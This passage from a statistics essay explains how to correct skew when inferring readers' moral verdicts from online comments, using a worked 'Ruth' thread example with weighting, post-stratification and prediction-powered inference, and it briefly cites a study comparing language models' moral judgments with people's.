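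*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) raises a similar problem in a study of whistleblowing. People and five models judged someone who stayed silent or reported wrongdoing internally, to an outside body or to the public. The models' moral judgments resembled people's, but the motives they attributed did not. The correlations rest on only four averages, one for each kind of conduct, and the correlation for helpful motives is very imprecise. Still, matching judgments would not be enough for Hume, who held that an act matters as a sign of the person's character.

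### Weighting comments by how often each side writes

Comparing the text with measured reactions may show how it is skewed. A researcher may then be able to correct for the skew instead of discarding the text.

The simplest correction counts each comment as standing for all the readers on its side. Ruth's thread contained 24 comments that blamed her and 12 that did not. Suppose a private survey of readers has shown that 6 per cent of those who blame her comment, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Then:

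estimated readers = comments ÷ share who comment

There are 24 ÷ 0.06 = 400 readers who blame Ruth and 12 ÷ 0.02 = 600 who do not. So 40 per cent of readers blame her, compared with 67 per cent of commenters.

The correction removes the skew but makes chance matter more. Each comment clearing Ruth stands for 50 readers, so if 16 people had happened to clear her instead of 12, the estimate would have been 800 instead of 600. Even when the researcher knows both rates exactly, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 25 to 57 per cent with a thread this small. Pooling many similar threads gives a more precise average.

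The rates are also hard to obtain, because measuring them means surveying a thread's readers. A researcher who has done that already knows what those readers think and does not need to correct the comments. The method saves effort only if rates from some threads apply to others, and they may not. For example, if both sides of another thread had commented equally often, applying the rates from Ruth's thread would change a correct estimate of 67 per cent to an incorrect 40 per cent. A researcher should therefore measure the rates for several kinds of conflict and test the correction on threads that were not used to measure them.

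Weighting can also magnify insincere verdicts. Each reader who disapproved of what Ruth did but typed NTA to avoid an argument now counts as 50 readers who think she did nothing wrong.

### Post-stratification by age, gender or country

Post-stratification adjusts a sample so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. The researcher divides commenters into groups, calculates the share of each group who blame Ruth, and averages the results using the groups' true sizes:

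adjusted share = Σ (group's share of the population × share of the group's commenters who blame her)

Suppose women write 81 per cent of the comments, as in Hou and colleagues' final sample, and 60 per cent of the women blame Ruth, compared with 40 per cent of the men. The raw share is 0.81 × 60 + 0.19 × 40, or about 56 per cent. If the researcher wants to estimate the view of a population with equal numbers of women and men, she weights the two groups equally, and the adjusted share is 50 per cent.

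This method can work even on a very skewed sample. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman polled users of the Xbox games console, 93 per cent of whom were men. After adjustment, their results were similar to those of leading conventional polls. The researchers knew each respondent's party and previous vote, which strongly predict how someone will vote. We have no similarly predictive information about most AITA commenters. Age and gender have only small effects on their verdicts, so adjusting for them would usually move the result by a point or two.

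Post-stratification assumes that, within each group, people who comment think like people who don't, but in Ruth's case they don't. If 40 per cent of each gender blames her, and those who blame her are three times as likely to comment as those who don't, then 67 per cent of the commenters of each gender will blame her. Reweighting the groups won't change that figure.

Small groups also cause a problem, because one prolific commenter could noticeably change the result. In the 2019 survey of AITA users, 3.4 per cent were 45 or older, so in a sample of 1,000 commenters with the same age distribution, 34 people would represent everyone in that age group. Commenters of unknown age or gender, including most throwaway accounts, cannot be placed in any group.

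### Prediction-powered inference

A researcher may have rough estimates for thousands of stories but reliable measurements for only a few. Treating the estimates as measurements would carry over their errors, while using only the measurements would waste information. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) presents a method for combining the estimates with the measurements. The estimates can come from any source, including a language model or the share of comments in each thread that blame the poster.

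Let *f*(*x*) be the prediction for story *x*, and *y* the share of readers who blame the poster in a private survey. There are *N* stories with predictions only, and a random sample of *n* stories with both. The estimated average is:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*) + (1/*n*) Σ [*y* − *f*(*x*)]

The first sum gives the average prediction over the *N* stories, and the second gives the average prediction error in the sample.

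Suppose that in 10,000 threads an average of 30 per cent of comments blame the poster. The researcher picks another 200 stories at random from the same source and shows them to randomly chosen readers, who answer in private. On average, 38 per cent of these readers blame the poster, compared with 29 per cent of the comments on the same 200 stories. The comments therefore understate blame by nine points, and the corrected estimate is 30 + 9 = 39 per cent.

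The survey alone would have given 38 per cent, so the benefit lies mainly in precision. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance errors, is:

standard error = √(variance of the predictions ÷ *N* + variance of the prediction errors ÷ *n*)

Suppose that the survey results and the predictions each have a standard deviation of 20 points across stories, and that the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is 20 ÷ √200, or 1.4 points, for the survey alone and √(400 ÷ 10,000 + 100 ÷ 200), or 0.7 points, for the combined estimate. Without the predictions, the researcher would need survey results for about 740 stories to get the same standard error as the combined estimate.

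Poor predictions can make the original method less precise than the survey alone. If the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 2.1. The same team's *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a number, *λ*, that controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = survey average + *λ* × (average prediction for the *N* stories − average prediction for the sample)

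Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The procedure chooses *λ* from the data, and the result is essentially never less precise than either. In the example, the best value is about 0.86, which gives 38 + 0.86 × (30 − 29), or 38.9 per cent.

This method can make good use of a model whose ratings correlate highly with people's but are at the wrong level. Model A in the earlier table doubled every rating. With a large pool of predictions, the best *λ* for it would be about 0.5, which undoes the doubling. Its predictions would then be more useful than Model B's, although its uncorrected ratings were worse.

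*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many stories a researcher needs to survey. If the predictions are useless, the formulas reduce to the usual ones, and the researcher needs as many surveyed stories as without predictions. In the example above, the predictions have a correlation of 0.875 with the survey results, so the researcher needs only about a quarter as many.

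*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the researcher must generate the predictions independently of the data used for the estimate. A model trained on the survey results for the 200 stories will predict those results unusually well, so the measured error will be too small, and so will the correction for all the other stories. The correction may also be wrong if the 200 stories are not a random sample. If they are the most popular ones, for example, their average error may not apply to the rest.

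The correction also applies only to the average across stories. Comments might be nine points too low overall but 27 points too high in Ruth's thread. Adding nine points to her 67 per cent would move it further from the readers' 40 per cent. For a verdict on one story, the researcher has to survey people about that story or show that the errors follow a pattern, for example by type of conflict.

### People who never write

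Each correction deals differently with readers who never post or comment.

Weighting can account for readers who never comment if the researcher measured commenting rates among all readers. The 2 per cent rate for readers who do not blame Ruth could come from 600 people who each comment occasionally, or from 400 who comment 3 per cent of the time and 200 who never do. Either way, dividing 12 comments by 0.02 gives 600. But in the second case, if the researcher measured the rate only among people who comment at least sometimes, it would be 3 per cent, and dividing 12 by 0.03 gives 400, which leaves out the 200 who never comment.

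Even a correct count does not show what silent readers felt or why. If they think Ruth did nothing wrong because friends have let them down and they have learned not to mind, no comment contains that reason, so giving the existing comments more weight cannot reveal it. The formula also cannot estimate how many readers reached a verdict that nobody writes, because it would divide zero comments by a rate of zero. Post-stratification uses commenters of the same age or gender to stand in for silent readers, which assumes that the two groups react alike.

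Prediction-powered inference works for people who never write, as long as they answer the survey. When some people do neither, the researcher can calculate the range of possible values for the true share without guessing how those people would have answered. Suppose 800 of Ruth's 1,000 readers answer, and 320 of them blame her. If none of the other 200 blame her, the true share is 32 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 52 per cent. With the 36 comments alone, the same calculation gives a range from 2.4 to 98.8 per cent.

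Narrowing this range without further assumptions requires more answers. If reminders or better pay persuaded another 100 readers to respond, and 40 of them blamed Ruth, the range would shrink to between 36 and 46 per cent.
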